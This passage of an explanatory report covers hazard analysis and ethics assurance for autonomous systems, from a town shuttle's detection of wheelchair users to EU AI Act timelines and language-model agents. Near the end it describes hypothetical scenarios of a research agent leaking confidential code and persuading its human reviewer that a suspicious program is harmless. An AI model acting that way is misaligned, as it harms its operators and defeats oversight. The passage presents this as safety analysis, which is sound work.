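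Developers therefore test variations of a crash. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking in 20 versions of the Tempe crash, with different walking speeds and angles. The car avoided the woman in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In those 17, braking gave her time to walk out of the way, but Volvo assumed that she would keep walking at a constant speed. Someone who froze on seeing the car would not benefit in the same way. Volvo also assumed perfect sensors, though Thatcham, a British research centre, got broadly similar results with a real car and a dummy.

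### Why a fix needs its own validation

A fix can create a hazard, often the one the old design was meant to prevent. Uber had delayed emergency braking to avoid needless violent stops, so removing the delay could have brought them back. The company shortened the delay in steps, tested each step, and reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms. However, it was now testing at up to 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash, so the result does not show that the fix would be safe at 45 mph, where the car has to react to objects much farther away.

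*Engineering a Safer World* says that engineers must re-evaluate safety after every change. If they have recorded which hazards each design decision addresses, they need to repeat only the affected part of the analysis. This works better for a change to a braking rule than for a retrained detector, which has to go through the whole set of tests again.

Changes to the organisation need checking too. Uber put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away, and set up a separate safety department. Whether the chime keeps people attentive for months needs to be measured, for example by counting long glances away from the road. The NTSB, which can only make recommendations, also wanted changes beyond Uber. It asked NHTSA to require companies to submit safety assessments, until then voluntary, before testing on public roads. NHTSA (2020) replied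 by letter the following March.

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in vehicles already in service must recall them by notifying NHTSA and providing a remedy, which for a driverless car is often a software update. The recall gets the remedy into every car but does not show that the remedy works. A company can also narrow the operational design domain while it prepares a fix, as Waymo did when it stopped using freeways. This takes effect at once and needs no new software, but trips that move to city streets expose more pedestrians to the cars.

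California's restriction remains until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), so officials will have to decide what counts as a correction. Suppose the old software wrongly entered one in every 500 construction closures. By the same arithmetic as for miles without a failure, the new version would have to handle about 1,500 closures without an error to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it wrongly enters closures less often. Replaying the Route 101 closure would provide one of these tests. The rest would have to come from simulations, staged closures and drives with a person at the wheel, and would have to vary as much as real roadworks do.

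## Hazard analysis applied to social and ethical harm

Investigators can start from a crash because everyone agrees that it happened, but unfair treatment often leaves no such event. If the town shuttle drives past a wheelchair user at a stop, she may stop using it without anyone filing a report. Developers who want to prevent such harm therefore depend even more on analysis before release, and researchers have tried using FMEA and STPA to do this.

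### From injuries to other losses

Software can treat people unfairly while working as its developers specified. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* describes a commercial algorithm, applied to about 200 million Americans, that selected patients for extra help. It used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need. Health services had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the algorithm underestimated what Black patients needed. Correcting the target would have raised the percentage of Black patients selected for help from 17.7 to 46.5.

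The steps of FMEA and STPA can stay the same, but analysts have to change the inputs. They add harms such as loss of privacy, dignity or fair access to the usual injuries and damage. They measure failure rates separately for each group of people, because an average can conceal a high rate in a small group. Their analysis also covers the staff who collect data, approve releases and handle complaints.

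The hardest part of applying hazard analysis to social and ethical harm is agreeing on what counts as a loss. Everyone accepts that a broken leg is a loss, but people disagree about whether a difference in treatment is unfair and how large a difference they should tolerate.

### An FMEA for wheelchair users

Suppose one in 100 pedestrians in the shuttle's path uses a wheelchair, and the training pictures contain few wheelchair users. The detector reports people on foot too late in 1 of 1,000 encounters, and wheelchair users too late in 1 of 100. The ten shuttles together have 1,000 encounters a day, so the detector reports someone on foot too late about once a day and a wheelchair user too late about once every ten days.

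A team that scores occurrence across all encounters will therefore give wheelchair users the lower score, although each of them faces ten times the risk:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late report of a person on foot | 10 | 5 | 4 | 200 |
| Late report of a wheelchair user, counted across all encounters | 10 | 3 | 4 | 120 |
| The same failure, counted across encounters with wheelchair users | 10 | 7 | 4 | 280 |
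| Shuttle leaves a wheelchair user at a stop | 3 | 7 | 4 | 84 |

The detection score of 4 is too low for wheelchair users. A set of 3,000 recorded approaches would include only about 30 by wheelchair users, and the chance that none of those 30 reports is late, so that the test misses the problem, is 0.99³⁰, or 74 per cent. Raising the detection score to 8 doubles the third product to 560. To show that the rate of late reports for wheelchair users is below 1 in 1,000, the team would need about 3,000 approaches by wheelchair users, and would probably have to stage them.

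The product in the last row depends on how severe the team considers a missed shuttle. A severity of 3 suits a short delay. Someone who needs the shuttle to reach a hospital might rate it 8, which would raise the product to 224 and rank a missed shuttle above hitting a pedestrian. Few people would accept that ranking, even if they agreed with the severity rating.

### The same problem in STPA

For an STPA, the team might add two losses to its earlier list: wheelchair users cannot use the town centre on the same terms as everyone else, and people lose control over information about where they go. The control structure also has to extend beyond the vehicle to the people who shape it. Some entries in the table of unsafe actions might then be:

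| Who acts | Unsafe action | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Asks for pictures of wheelchair users after the data team has finished collecting | Nobody consulted wheelchair users at the start |
| Release manager | Approves a detector that is late ten times as often for wheelchair users | The test report gives only the average |
| Remote operator | Sends the shuttle on while a wheelchair user is waiting to board | The door camera does not show the ramp |
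| Complaints office | Does not tell the developer about missed passengers | Staff sort complaints by stop, not by type of problem |

Each explanation suggests a remedy. For example, the developer could require every test report to list late detections by group.

STPA also helps the team notice when a remedy for one loss causes another. Suppose the developer offers wheelchair users a transmitter that the shuttle can detect from 50 metres away. Collisions would become less likely, but the operator could track the users' movements, and anyone without a transmitter would be no safer. In the FMEA, the transmitter would appear only as a lower occurrence score.

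The FMEA traces the problem to the training images and gives testers a rate to measure. The STPA identifies four points at which someone could have intervened, but doesn't show how often each omission occurs. Both analyses require someone to have thought of wheelchair users.

### Both methods on image generators

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison for text-to-image tools. They gathered information from 15 artists and 8 people who develop, evaluate or manage such tools. They then applied each method to the preparation of training data, the model combined with its filters, and an artist's use of the finished tool. In total, the FMEAs produced 47 failure modes and the STPAs produced 47 unsafe control actions. Each of the six analyses took the lead author 10 to 12 hours.

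Both methods showed that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words. Many such words come from marginalised groups, so the tool might serve artists from those groups badly. Only the STPA identified problems between teams, such as responsible AI specialists giving the product team their filtering requirements too late.

The equal totals are a coincidence and do not mean that the methods are equally good, since one counts failure modes and the other counts unsafe actions. The totals also do not show how many of the problems were real. The researchers compared their findings with published work, but they acknowledge that predictions of failures that have not happened yet are hard to validate. They also analysed the tools from outside, without the developers taking part directly.

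### What practitioners thought

The interviews by Rismani and colleagues mentioned earlier provide early evidence on how such methods might fit into companies. Between June and August 2022, they spoke to 30 practitioners at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning: 11 researchers, 9 analysts or advisers, 8 managers and 2 engineers. The interviewer spent about five minutes introducing each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then ten minutes discussing it.

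Participants strongly agreed that the methods would add useful structure to their existing work, which combined literature searches, brainstorming and software tests in ways that varied by product. Many liked FMEA's ordered steps, and a few noted that they already did something similar. Participants also liked that STPA begins with the people affected and what those people could lose. However, they found that FMEA lacked a systematic way to consider how people interact with a system, and some worried that STPA's control loops would oversimplify social relationships.

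Participants expected their employers to be a bigger obstacle than the methods. Companies reward product teams for launches, and one ethics analyst said it was hard to get teams to reduce risks "because they just want to launch the product". Participants also lacked time, suitable data and colleagues who knew where people would use the product. One researcher said that for some future harms, "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely", which leaves little basis for an occurrence score.

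These were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, most of them at large companies. They are good evidence that practitioners wanted more structure in 2022. A favourable reaction to a five-minute introduction is much weaker evidence of whether they would keep using a method, and no evidence of whether it would prevent harm.

### PHASE

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) turned STPA into a guideline for AI, the Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). They developed it through three case studies: a Dutch model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian program that learns to set insulin doses, and image generators for artists planning a film.

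Under PHASE, analysts consider safety losses, performance losses and "sociotechnical" harms such as loss of privacy or justice. PHASE suggests listing four to six losses in total and no more than ten. Analysts also have to check who controls whom in practice. For example, the sepsis model only informs doctors if they may ignore its warnings, but it effectively controls them if the hospital requires them to comply. PHASE also adds a type of loss scenario in which retraining or new uses change what a system can do faster than anyone updates the safeguards.

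The guideline's running example is COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In one unsafe action, the judge enters incorrect information, possibly because the program returns a score without feedback on data quality. A developer might therefore require the program to flag missing or implausible entries.

Rismani and colleagues argue that checking a model alone can miss such problems. Even if the sepsis model passed tests of accuracy and fairness, a doctor could misunderstand its warning and make the wrong diagnosis. The argument is convincing, but the case studies do not show that PHASE prevents such errors. The sepsis model was running in the background for research, and doctors were not yet using it for diagnosis. The researchers also piloted the guideline with students on a graduate course, which helped them improve it but could not show how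 it would affect a product.

The case study also shows how much the results depend on the analyst. Its list of losses for the sepsis model includes the doctor's reputation but not unequal treatment of babies, although fairness appears later in one of the hazards. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds work on the same system and compare their lists.

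### Audits built around FMEA

Some auditors use FMEA to decide what to test. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji and colleagues, proposes an audit that a company's own staff carry out before release. Its five stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection (SMACTR). The auditors start the FMEA during mapping, use its ranking to choose tests, and update it with the results. In the last stage, they and the engineers agree on remedies.

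Two invented clients illustrate the procedure. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The audit finds that the booth would fail some autistic people and people from cultures with different smiling customs. The company could train it on more varied faces and make the automatic trigger optional. The other client wants a tool that screens for child abuse, where a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death. In this case, the company might delay or cancel the project.

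*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapted the procedure for hospitals. Hospital staff usually cannot change an algorithm, but they can change when and for whom they use it. If an algorithm performs worse for some groups of patients, auditors treat this as a question of justice and look for ways to compensate those groups. Liu and colleagues value FMEA as a guide to critical thinking rather than as a way to decide whether a system is acceptable, and they warn that its results can be incomplete and hard to reproduce.

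They also point to an audit of a program that detects hip fractures. According to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022), the audit found that the program's sensitivity, the share of fractures it detects, fell at the threshold chosen in advance, and that the program repeatedly failed in several conditions. This is better evidence than an example with an invented client, because the auditors found real barriers to clinical use before the program reached patients. But any careful test on new patients would probably have revealed the fall in sensitivity, so it is unclear how much the FMEA contributed.

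### A welfare tool in daily use

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent test on a working system. The researchers applied STPA to Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that its developers derived from the law and does not learn from data. Eight people informed the study: four municipal employees, two from the ombudsman's office, which mediates between citizens and the city, and two from civil society organisations. Six of them marked up diagrams of the system, and the researchers then completed the analysis.

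In one loss scenario, Avola uses outdated personal data and wrongly recommends refusing benefits. The caseworker makes the final decision but may be short of time, and may have to justify any disagreement with Avola to quality-control staff. If the caseworker accepts the recommendation, the applicant can complain, but the city passes the complaint to the same caseworker. Unless someone looks for patterns across complaints, the developer may never learn of a recurring error.

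The city's public register of algorithms recorded that staff had assessed Avola's effects on fundamental rights, but not their findings. The researchers obtained the assessment. The city had been asked how it measured Avola's errors and had answered that the errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached".

The absence of that number is the study's firmest finding, because it is a documented gap that the city can close. The loss scenarios remain hypothetical. The researchers found no evidence of rights violations in the assessment and did not measure how often Avola or the caseworkers were wrong. They showed that STPA revealed more than the public register, which is an easy standard to exceed.

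### Objections and replies

Critics can object that many social harms are hard to score because people dispute them or because they affect many people slightly. Analysts can respond by giving a range instead of a number and checking whether the ranking changes. If the severity of a missed shuttle could be anything from 3 to 8, the team needs to discuss it rather than do more arithmetic. STPA avoids the problem by not requiring scores. Neither approach helps much with gradual harms. If the shuttles' cameras film the town centre all day, residents may slowly lose their privacy even though no single recording seems worth listing as a hazard.

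The people who are harmed are also often absent from the analysis. Representatives can help, as in the Dutch study, where someone from the ombudsman's office raised the problem of outdated data. But no benefit applicants took part, and another member of the office's staff called the approach "a completely different way of thinking" from their own work, which starts with the citizen. The shuttle's developer could ask wheelchair users directly. They might explain that they have to travel along the road where a kerb has no ramp. Tests with people crossing the road would not cover this situation.

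As for weak incentives, the analysis takes little time if it can be done in 10 to 12 hours, but acting on it can delay a launch, and the analysts may have no authority to insist. Rismani and colleagues point out that the car and medical device industries adopted safety engineering alongside regulation and organisational change. A town could likewise make the analysis a condition of its shuttle contract. The analysis would then get done, but it could still have gaps, as the Dutch city's completed form did. De Troya and colleagues think those gaps probably came from a lack of expertise or resources, which a stricter rule would not supply.

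A table can also make a moral decision look technical, because it contains only the result. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* raises the question of how close to equal a system's performance across groups must be, but leaves the threshold for others to set. The shuttle's team could require equal rates of late detection across groups, but it could meet that requirement by making the detector worse for people on foot. Applying the same maximum rate to every group would avoid this but still allow one group to face more risk than another, so someone has to choose between the two requirements.

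PHASE's developers reply that writing down the losses makes omissions visible and open to challenge. They are right, provided that outsiders can read the list, which the Dutch register did not allow. Even a published list does not address whether a task should be automated at all. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender, which FMEA or STPA might make slightly safer without settling that question.

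### Testing whether the analysis prevents harm

None of these studies compared the harm from products developed with and without such an analysis. Such a comparison is feasible for the shuttle's detector. Several teams could carry out an STPA with wheelchair users before collecting their data, while others spent the same hours on ordinary testing. Each finished detector would then be tested in 3,000 staged approaches by wheelchair users. A detector that reports late in 1 of 100 approaches would produce about 30 late reports, and one that reports late in 1 of 500 would produce about 6, a difference too large to put down to chance. Each group would need several teams, because one team may be better than another.

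Dignity and fair access are harder to measure. Counting complaints could mislead, because a developer who makes it easier to complain will receive more complaints. Researchers would have to ask wheelchair users, including those who have stopped using the shuttle, about their experiences with it.

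## Arguing that a system is ethically acceptable and trustworthy

Hazard analysis can show that the town shuttle serves wheelchair users worse than other people, but the town still has to decide whether that is acceptable. Some researchers want developers to defend such decisions with an argument structured like a safety case, which they call an ethics assurance case. Its top claim is that using the system for a stated purpose, in a stated setting, is ethically acceptable.

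### The PRAISE pattern

PRAISE (principles-based ethics assurance) is a reusable template for arguing that a system is ethically acceptable. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) presented it in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* and based it on four principles from medical ethics: do good, do no unjustified harm, respect people's autonomy, and be just. They regard safety as part of ethics because avoiding harm is an ethical duty, so a vehicle's safety case becomes one branch of a larger ethical argument.

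Under this definition, a system's use is ethically acceptable if the people it affects "could not reasonably reject" the decision to deploy it. One taxi driver's objection would defeat a claim of acceptability only if it were reasonable among people who give each other's interests equal respect.

Porter and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an imagined robotaxi service in a city centre. The developer has four tasks:

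1. List the groups that should benefit, and estimate how likely and how important each benefit is. Passengers might travel more cheaply, and residents might breathe cleaner air.
2. List the groups that the service could harm, and how badly. Besides injuries, the harms include stress, loss of privacy and taxi drivers' loss of work.
3. Check whether the service deceives or manipulates people, ignores what matters to them, or leaves them unable to stop it. Someone travelling alone at night, for example, might not want the car to pick up a drunken stag party.
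4. Compare the three sets of results and decide whether the benefits, risks and limits on autonomy fall fairly across the groups.

Some distributions of risk and benefit are unacceptable from the start. No group may bear risk without benefit, and if a group gains very little, the developer must increase its benefit or compensate it. Porter and colleagues assume that a service that cannot meet these conditions should not go ahead. The developer must also check that the service does not entrench existing inequalities, for instance by making low-income residents travel farther for affordable transport.

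Transparency supports all four tasks. Developers have to explain their own decisions as well as the system's behaviour, and the information they give must be sufficient, true, relevant and clear. Too much information can distract readers from a problem.

### Who bears the shuttle's risk

The town might claim in its ethics case that the shuttle does not shift risk onto pedestrians who gain nothing from it. Suppose that over ten years, human-driven vehicles on the route would injure 10 of their own occupants and 4 pedestrians, while shuttles carrying the same people would injure 3 occupants and 6 pedestrians. Total injuries fall from 14 to 9, so the shuttle has a positive risk balance. But the total does not show that the risk to pedestrians rises by half.

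Injury counts would take too long to reveal this. Even if the risk to pedestrians had not changed, there would be a 21 per cent chance of six or more injuries in ten years. The town could instead count forced moves, in which a pedestrian has to jump back or hurry to avoid a vehicle. Suppose it films human-driven minibuses for a month before the launch and the shuttles for a month afterwards, with 30,000 encounters in each month. If forced moves rise from 60 to 90, chance alone would produce a difference that large in only about one in 70 such comparisons. The evidence is still indirect, because it depends on the assumption that more forced moves mean more injuries.

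The claim also depends on what pedestrians gain. People who never ride the shuttle might enjoy quieter streets, but only if it replaces car journeys. If 420 of its 600 daily passengers used to walk or take the bus, it removes at most 180 car journeys a day. In a town centre with 9,000 daily car journeys, that is a 2 per cent reduction, which few pedestrians would notice. Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits".

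| Part of the claim | Evidence that could support it | Evidence that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians face no more risk than before | Forced moves per 1,000 encounters, before and after the launch | A rise for pedestrians overall or for one group |
| People who never ride the shuttle gain something | Traffic counts, air measurements, surveys | Most passengers used to walk or take the bus |
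| Pedestrians can still cross where they like | Observations of where people cross | New railings, or people avoiding the route |
| The town compensates for any remaining imbalance | A funded plan with dates | Promised crossings that nobody has built |

The third row is necessary because railings could reduce collisions by restricting the people at risk instead of improving the shuttle.

The result can also depend on how the town groups people. Wheelchair users may face ten times the risk of late detection, and they may be unable to board if the remote operator cannot see the ramp. They would then bear risk and gain nothing, which PRAISE rules out even if pedestrians as a whole were better off. A month of filming would include only about 300 encounters with wheelchair users, which is probably enough to reveal a tenfold rise in forced moves but not a 50% rise.

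If the claim fails, the town could limit the shuttle to 10 km/h in the busiest 500 metres. This would shorten its stopping distance there from 6.6 to 2.4 metres and add 90 seconds to each passenger's journey. Engineers can check both figures by measurement, but not whether passengers ought to accept the delay.

### Linking ethical claims to technical ones

A claim that a system is safe for pedestrians depends on how well a particular neural network detects them. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) connects claims about the whole system to claims about the network. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Developers balance safety against values such as privacy, integrate technical and social claims, and ground both in established practices such as hazard analysis.

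PRAISE forms the top level of the argument. At the next level, developers use SACE to argue that the whole system is safe. The lowest level concerns the model inside the system. Developers use AMLAS for a single-purpose model, such as the shuttle's detector, but for a general-purpose model they argue that it lacks dangerous capabilities or that safeguards control them.

Habli and colleagues illustrate the link between levels with a program that learns to recommend treatment for sepsis. A sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. The original program recommended a large change in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for doctors treating the same patients. The developers gave the program information about dose changes and penalised large ones during training, which reduced the figure to 8 per cent.

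A reviewer can trace a danger to patients to a term in the training formula. The 8 per cent rate is still more than twice the doctors' rate, though, and because the comparison used past cases, it does not show that patients would do better. The example also does not reach the ethical level, since it does not examine which patients would bear the remaining risk.

For the shuttle, the same chain could link the claim about pedestrians to the rate of late detections for wheelchair users, and that rate to the number of wheelchair users in the training images. The developer would then know which ethical claims to recheck after retraining. It is uncertain whether this works in practice. Habli and colleagues, whose research centre in York also developed the component methods, call for case studies on real systems.

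### E-LENS

*E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) starts from what users require of a system and applies STPA to derive ethical requirements, replacing unsafe control actions with "unethical AI actions". Under transparency, for example, one loss is that the system cannot explain a decision in a way all users understand. A wrong explanation, possibly caused by unsuitable data, is a hazard that could lead to this loss. The resulting requirement, which testers can check, is that the data used to evaluate explanations must resemble the system's real inputs.

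The E-LENS software turns such requirements into questions for the developer. It also calculates fairness and how faithfully an explanation reflects the model's reasons. An ethics validator comments on each answer until satisfied, a regulator checks the result, and the software produces a report.

Zhou and Chen applied E-LENS to a system that shortlists job applicants. They say this demonstrates that E-LENS is effective, but they report no fairness scores, no faults found by the process and no changes to the shortlisting system. The case study shows only that the software can guide a developer and a validator through the questions. Four of the eight example losses for transparency are missing documents, which a company could supply without making its shortlists any fairer.

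A more serious weakness is that Zhou and Chen define users as people who rely on the system to inform their decisions, which in this case means recruiters. Rejected applicants fit only under "general public", which Zhou and Chen leave out of their model of who depends on whom. Applied to the shuttle in the same way, the method could record the operator's requirements and miss those of pedestrians. PRAISE avoids this by starting with everyone the system affects.

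### Standards and laws

Several standards and laws also turn ethical aims into checks, though their legal force varies widely. BS 8611, a British guide published in 2016 and revised in 2023, extends robot hazard analysis to ethical hazards such as deception, loss of privacy and excessive trust. The shuttle's designers might record that a friendly voice could make passengers trust the vehicle too much, and they might then choose a plainer one.

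IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from an international engineering association, starts earlier in the design. Developers ask affected people what they value, rank the answers and turn them into requirements. If shoppers value crossing wherever they like, the shuttle might be required to give way to them even where there is no marked crossing.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It also lists characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, privacy, transparency and fairness, and acknowledges that they can conflict.

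The European Union's AI Act is the only one of the four that is law. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. They must reduce these risks, test the system against metrics they set beforehand, and continue the process throughout the system's life. They must also judge the residual risk "acceptable", a word that the Act, like a safety case, does not define.

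| | Main task | Legal force | What the developer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| BS 8611 | Find and reduce ethical hazards | Voluntary guidance | How serious each ethical harm is |
| IEEE 7000 | Turn people's values into requirements | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | How to rank conflicting values |
| NIST framework | Manage risks across an organisation | Voluntary | How much risk to tolerate |
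| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Manage the risks of a high-risk system | Binding once the high-risk rules apply | Whether the residual risk is acceptable |

Providers do not yet have to comply with Article 9. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment dated 8 July, postponed the high-risk rules and entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The earlier date covers recruitment software like that in the E-LENS case study, because the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting tools as high-risk.

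The Act leaves vehicles such as the town shuttle to the EU's vehicle approval laws, so Article 9 would not bind the manufacturer directly. The Commission has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

The 2026 amendment put machinery in a similar position. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that the Commission has until August 2028 to add the missing safeguards to machinery law. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record that would help find the cause. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, by contrast, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real", since they mainly allow more time.

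Part of that time is for writing technical standards, which would give providers a recognised way to show that they comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

### Can developers argue ethics as they argue safety?

Supporters can point out that every safety case already contains an ethical judgement, because engineering alone cannot define "acceptably safe". Writing that judgement down lets people challenge it. If the town's case includes the claim that pedestrians' safety justifies a 90-second delay, a passenger can dispute it. A single argument also reveals conflicts that people would miss by checking safety and privacy separately, such as the one over giving wheelchair users transmitters.

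Munn, one critic of ethical principles, calls them meaningless, isolated and toothless because their terms are vague, engineers ignore them, and nobody enforces them. Porter and colleagues reply that PRAISE defines its terms, includes trade-offs in the argument and can draw on detailed technical work such as data checks. They also expect regulation to make ethical concerns harder to ignore. Their reply is only partly convincing. They leave open what counts as an "undue" limit on autonomy and how to measure psychological harm or loss of privacy. Regulation may help with enforcement, but the AI Act does not require an ethics assurance case.

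Evidence also cannot settle every disagreement about an ethics case. Engineers who disagree about the shuttle's brakes can measure them, but residents who agree on every figure about the slower shuttle may still disagree about whether the delay is fair. Evidence can therefore defeat an ethics case, for example by showing that pedestrians gain nothing, but it cannot establish the top claim without a value judgement. The same is true of a safety case, although regulators have agreed on reference points for safety, such as the careful driver, and no comparable reference exists for dignity.

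Someone therefore has to make the judgement. Porter and colleagues propose that specialists and affected groups, or their trusted representatives, move back and forth between principles, intuitions and practical limits, adjusting the plan until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise. They want vulnerable groups to be adequately represented, and they want an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep powerful parties from dominating. They do not say what happens if the group never agrees, or who appoints the independent person. In the town, the elected council could make the final decision so that someone is accountable, although visitors who walk through the centre have no vote there.

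The group also has to decide whose interests to include. Porter and colleagues ask whether the argument should extend to miners, the workers who label training images, and future generations. A narrow scope keeps the work manageable, but they warn that it could become "wilful myopia". The town could reasonably focus on its own streets if it lists in its case the groups it leaves out.

Finally, an ethics case could become a paperwork exercise. Habli and colleagues accept that this happens to safety cases, as the Nimrod review found, and that critics see no robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. They also accept that people adopt safety cases because the method seems sensible, without conclusive evidence of its value. The danger is probably greater for ethics cases, because an unfair service may never have an accident that exposes a weak argument. Companies that reward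 launches, as practitioners described in the earlier interviews, also have little reason to look for counter-evidence.

Porter and colleagues propose judging PRAISE by whether it reveals problems that other methods miss and leads to concrete changes, and they do not want developers to use it as a checklist. One such change in their robotaxi example is that the council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service if quality falls below an agreed threshold. The town could set a similar threshold for pedestrians by announcing before the launch that it will suspend the shuttle if forced moves exceed 2.5 per 1,000 encounters in any month. In the shuttle example, 90 forced moves in 30,000 encounters would be a rate of 3 per 1,000, so the town would have to suspend the service or publicly explain why it had changed its mind.

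## Applying the methods to general-purpose AI agents

Suppose the town also uses another autonomous system, a language-model agent that answers complaints about the shuttle. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when software lets it act through tools. This agent can read passengers' records, send emails, issue refunds and run small programs it writes. It could email one passenger's medical details to another.

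The town cannot define an operational design domain for this agent as it did for the shuttle. It can cap refunds at £50, but it cannot list everything passengers might write, and a tool that runs programs can do almost anything the computer permits. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes agents that browse the internet, write code and work with other agents, and warns that the potential harm grows with an agent's access and the stakes of its task.

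Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Suppliers may also update a model without telling the organisations that use it. The shuttle's developer knows when it has retrained the detector, but the town might not know that its model has been updated and could keep relying on tests of the old version.

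Many customers use the same model, so one flaw can cause failures in many places. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a one-in-a-billion failure could occur many times if a billion people ran agents. At a billion tasks a day, it would happen about once a day. To show by ordinary testing that the rate is below one in a billion, a developer would need three billion runs without a failure.

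### What STPA adds

According to Mylius, the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways of identifying hazards, but no systematic method. He tried STPA on an agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak the company's confidential code. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for the same situation, so he could compare his analysis with theirs.

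The analysis added human and organisational causes. In one loss scenario, staff notice the agent trying to send code out but delay shutting it down because an urgent project depends on it, and the security team lacks the authority to insist. In another, the agent persuades the person who reviews its work that a suspicious program is harmless. In a third, technical scenario, a command to erase the agent's memory fails, and nobody finds out because the design doesn't include a check that the erasure worked.

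Testing the model alone would reveal none of these problems. STPA also records the hazard each scenario leads to, which makes the safety case easier to revise.

The comparison was an easy test for STPA, however, because the earlier sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius also took his hazards from an existing list of 18, followed up one of them, and chose four unsafe actions to illustrate the method. He therefore shows that STPA can find such causes, but not how many it finds or misses. He does not claim that only STPA would have found these causes. He recommends that a company assign one or two people to try STPA on a real system, record the hours they spend, and count the serious scenarios that the company's existing process had missed.

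### Estimating one-in-a-billion events

STPA does not estimate how often the agent would leak code. Yang and colleagues address part of this problem by estimating the probability that a specified event occurs in a language model's output when the instruction is fixed. The model chooses each token partly by chance, so the same instruction can produce harmless output a million times and then something harmful.

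They use importance sampling, which makes the event more common and then weights each result to correct for this. For the shuttle, the developers could simply simulate more glare. For a language model, they would have to change the probabilities of tokens throughout the text in a coordinated way. Yang and colleagues do this by training a slightly altered copy of the model:

1. The copy generates 128 outputs.
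2. The program adjusts the copy's weights to make the event more likely, with a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities at each token.
3. If the importance weights vary too much, the program increases the penalty.
4. After 300 rounds, the copy generates new outputs, and the program uses these for the estimate.

The penalty matters because small differences in token probabilities multiply over an output. If the original model is 10 per cent more likely than the copy to produce each of 50 tokens, the output's importance weight is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, and a few such outputs can dominate an estimate.

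Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with two models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. They chose these events because they could calculate the true probability independently. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position, so ordinary runs provide an accurate reference figure even if the token never appears.

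The table shows how many outputs it took for 95 per cent of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth. All the results are for GPT-2 Small. The last column also accounts for training the copy.

| Event | Probability | Ordinary sampling | Altered copy, after training | Computing cost compared with ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token in 50 (average of ten events) | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 92 million | 1,103 | About 950 times lower |
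| "The", "was" and "connect" in that order | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times lower |
| The same three words in any order | 1 in 270,000 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times lower |
| "The", "was" and "and" in any order | 1 in 150 | 455 | 256 | About 150 times higher |

The method is therefore worthwhile only for rare events. For the 60 rarest single-token events on GPT-2 Small, with probabilities down to one in a billion, 95 per cent of estimates made with 128 outputs were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. If the true probability were 1 in 100 million, most estimates would lie between 1 in 1.5 billion and 1 in 7 million. That is accurate enough to distinguish a daily problem from one that occurs once a decade, but not to check a precise target. Errors were generally larger on Gemma-2.

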